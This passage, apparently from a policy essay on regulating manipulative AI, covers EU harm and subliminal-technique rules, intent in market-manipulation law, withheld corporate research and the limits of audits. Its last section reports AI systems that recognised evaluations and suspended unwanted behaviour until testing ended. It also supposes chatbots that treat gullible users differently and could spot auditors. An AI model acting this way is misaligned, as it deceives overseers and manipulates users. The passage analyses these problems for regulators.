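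**Significant harm.** The system must cause significant harm or be likely to. The 2021 proposal recognised only physical and psychological harm, and Cohen pointed out that widespread manipulation of voters might cause neither while still damaging democratic institutions. The later wording is broader and includes harm to groups. Cohen's other objections still apply to some extent. It's hard to trace a causal link through a system whose workings nobody can fully explain. The 2021 proposal also presumed there was no causal link if the harm came from factors outside the company's control, and a change of taste always works together with other things in a person's life. A 2-point change in warmth towards a political party would probably not count as significant harm to any one participant, but the same change across an electorate might matter a good deal.

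EU broadcasting law takes a simpler approach. As Cohen notes, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires member states to ban subliminal techniques in commercial communications whether or not they work, so a regulator needs evidence only that a technique was used. Extending this approach to all manipulative techniques would make enforcement much easier, but it would require a precise list, and the ban would not cover a system that changes people by an unlisted method.

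The EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess. This assessment doesn't require finding a victim, so developers can do it before release.

### Intent in market-manipulation law

Financial regulators faced the problem of manipulative algorithms earlier, because software already does most of the trading on electronic markets. They generally describe market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply, demand or price. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

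Suppose a trading program learns by trial and error that it earns more when it places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept. Other traders see the orders, think demand is rising and push up the price. A British regulator could focus on the false impression, but an American one would also have to show intent, and the firm could truthfully say that nobody told the program to do this. The definitions of machine intent already described might help, but Carroll and colleagues note a lack of legal precedent on intent in algorithms.

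Dropping the intent requirement leaves some problems unsolved, particularly in criminal law, where punishing people for results they didn't intend is controversial. Courts may also continue to consider intent. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require it, yet Willis finds that courts still treat it as key evidence.

Manipulation is also easier to detect in markets than in recommenders, because an exchange records every order and other traders' orders show what real demand looks like. No similar record exists of what a viewer would have wanted without the video service.

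### Withheld results and behaviour under test

A company that finds evidence of manipulation in its own product has an incentive to withhold it. Carroll and colleagues note that publishing it would probably bring repercussions, and that executives may withdraw funding from research that threatens profits. An outsider who sees only reassuring studies can't tell whether the product is safe or the company withheld unfavorable ones. Registering an experiment before it begins, as Gauthier, Piccardi and Liu each did with their colleagues, makes a missing result easier to notice. A regulator could require companies to register their internal experiments on users' preferences in the same way.

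Independent research also has limits. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used, and 85% said they had kept to the assigned one most or all of the time. Their sample was also too small to compare different kinds of users reliably. A platform can change its algorithm mid-study without telling anyone, so an audit describes the system only as it was when the data were collected.

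A system may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Franklin and colleagues mention AI systems that learned to recognise an evaluation and suspended their unwanted behaviour until it was over. They would classify this as deception. A chatbot that has learned to use cues in the conversation to treat gullible users differently could learn to recognise auditors in the same way.

If an auditor runs 300 test conversations and finds no manipulation, the usual statistical rule puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the tests are a random sample of the conversations the auditor cares about. If the chatbot can tell test conversations from ordinary ones, running 3,000 more tests of the same kind won't help. The auditor would need a random sample of conversations from ordinary use, which the company holds, with users' privacy protected.
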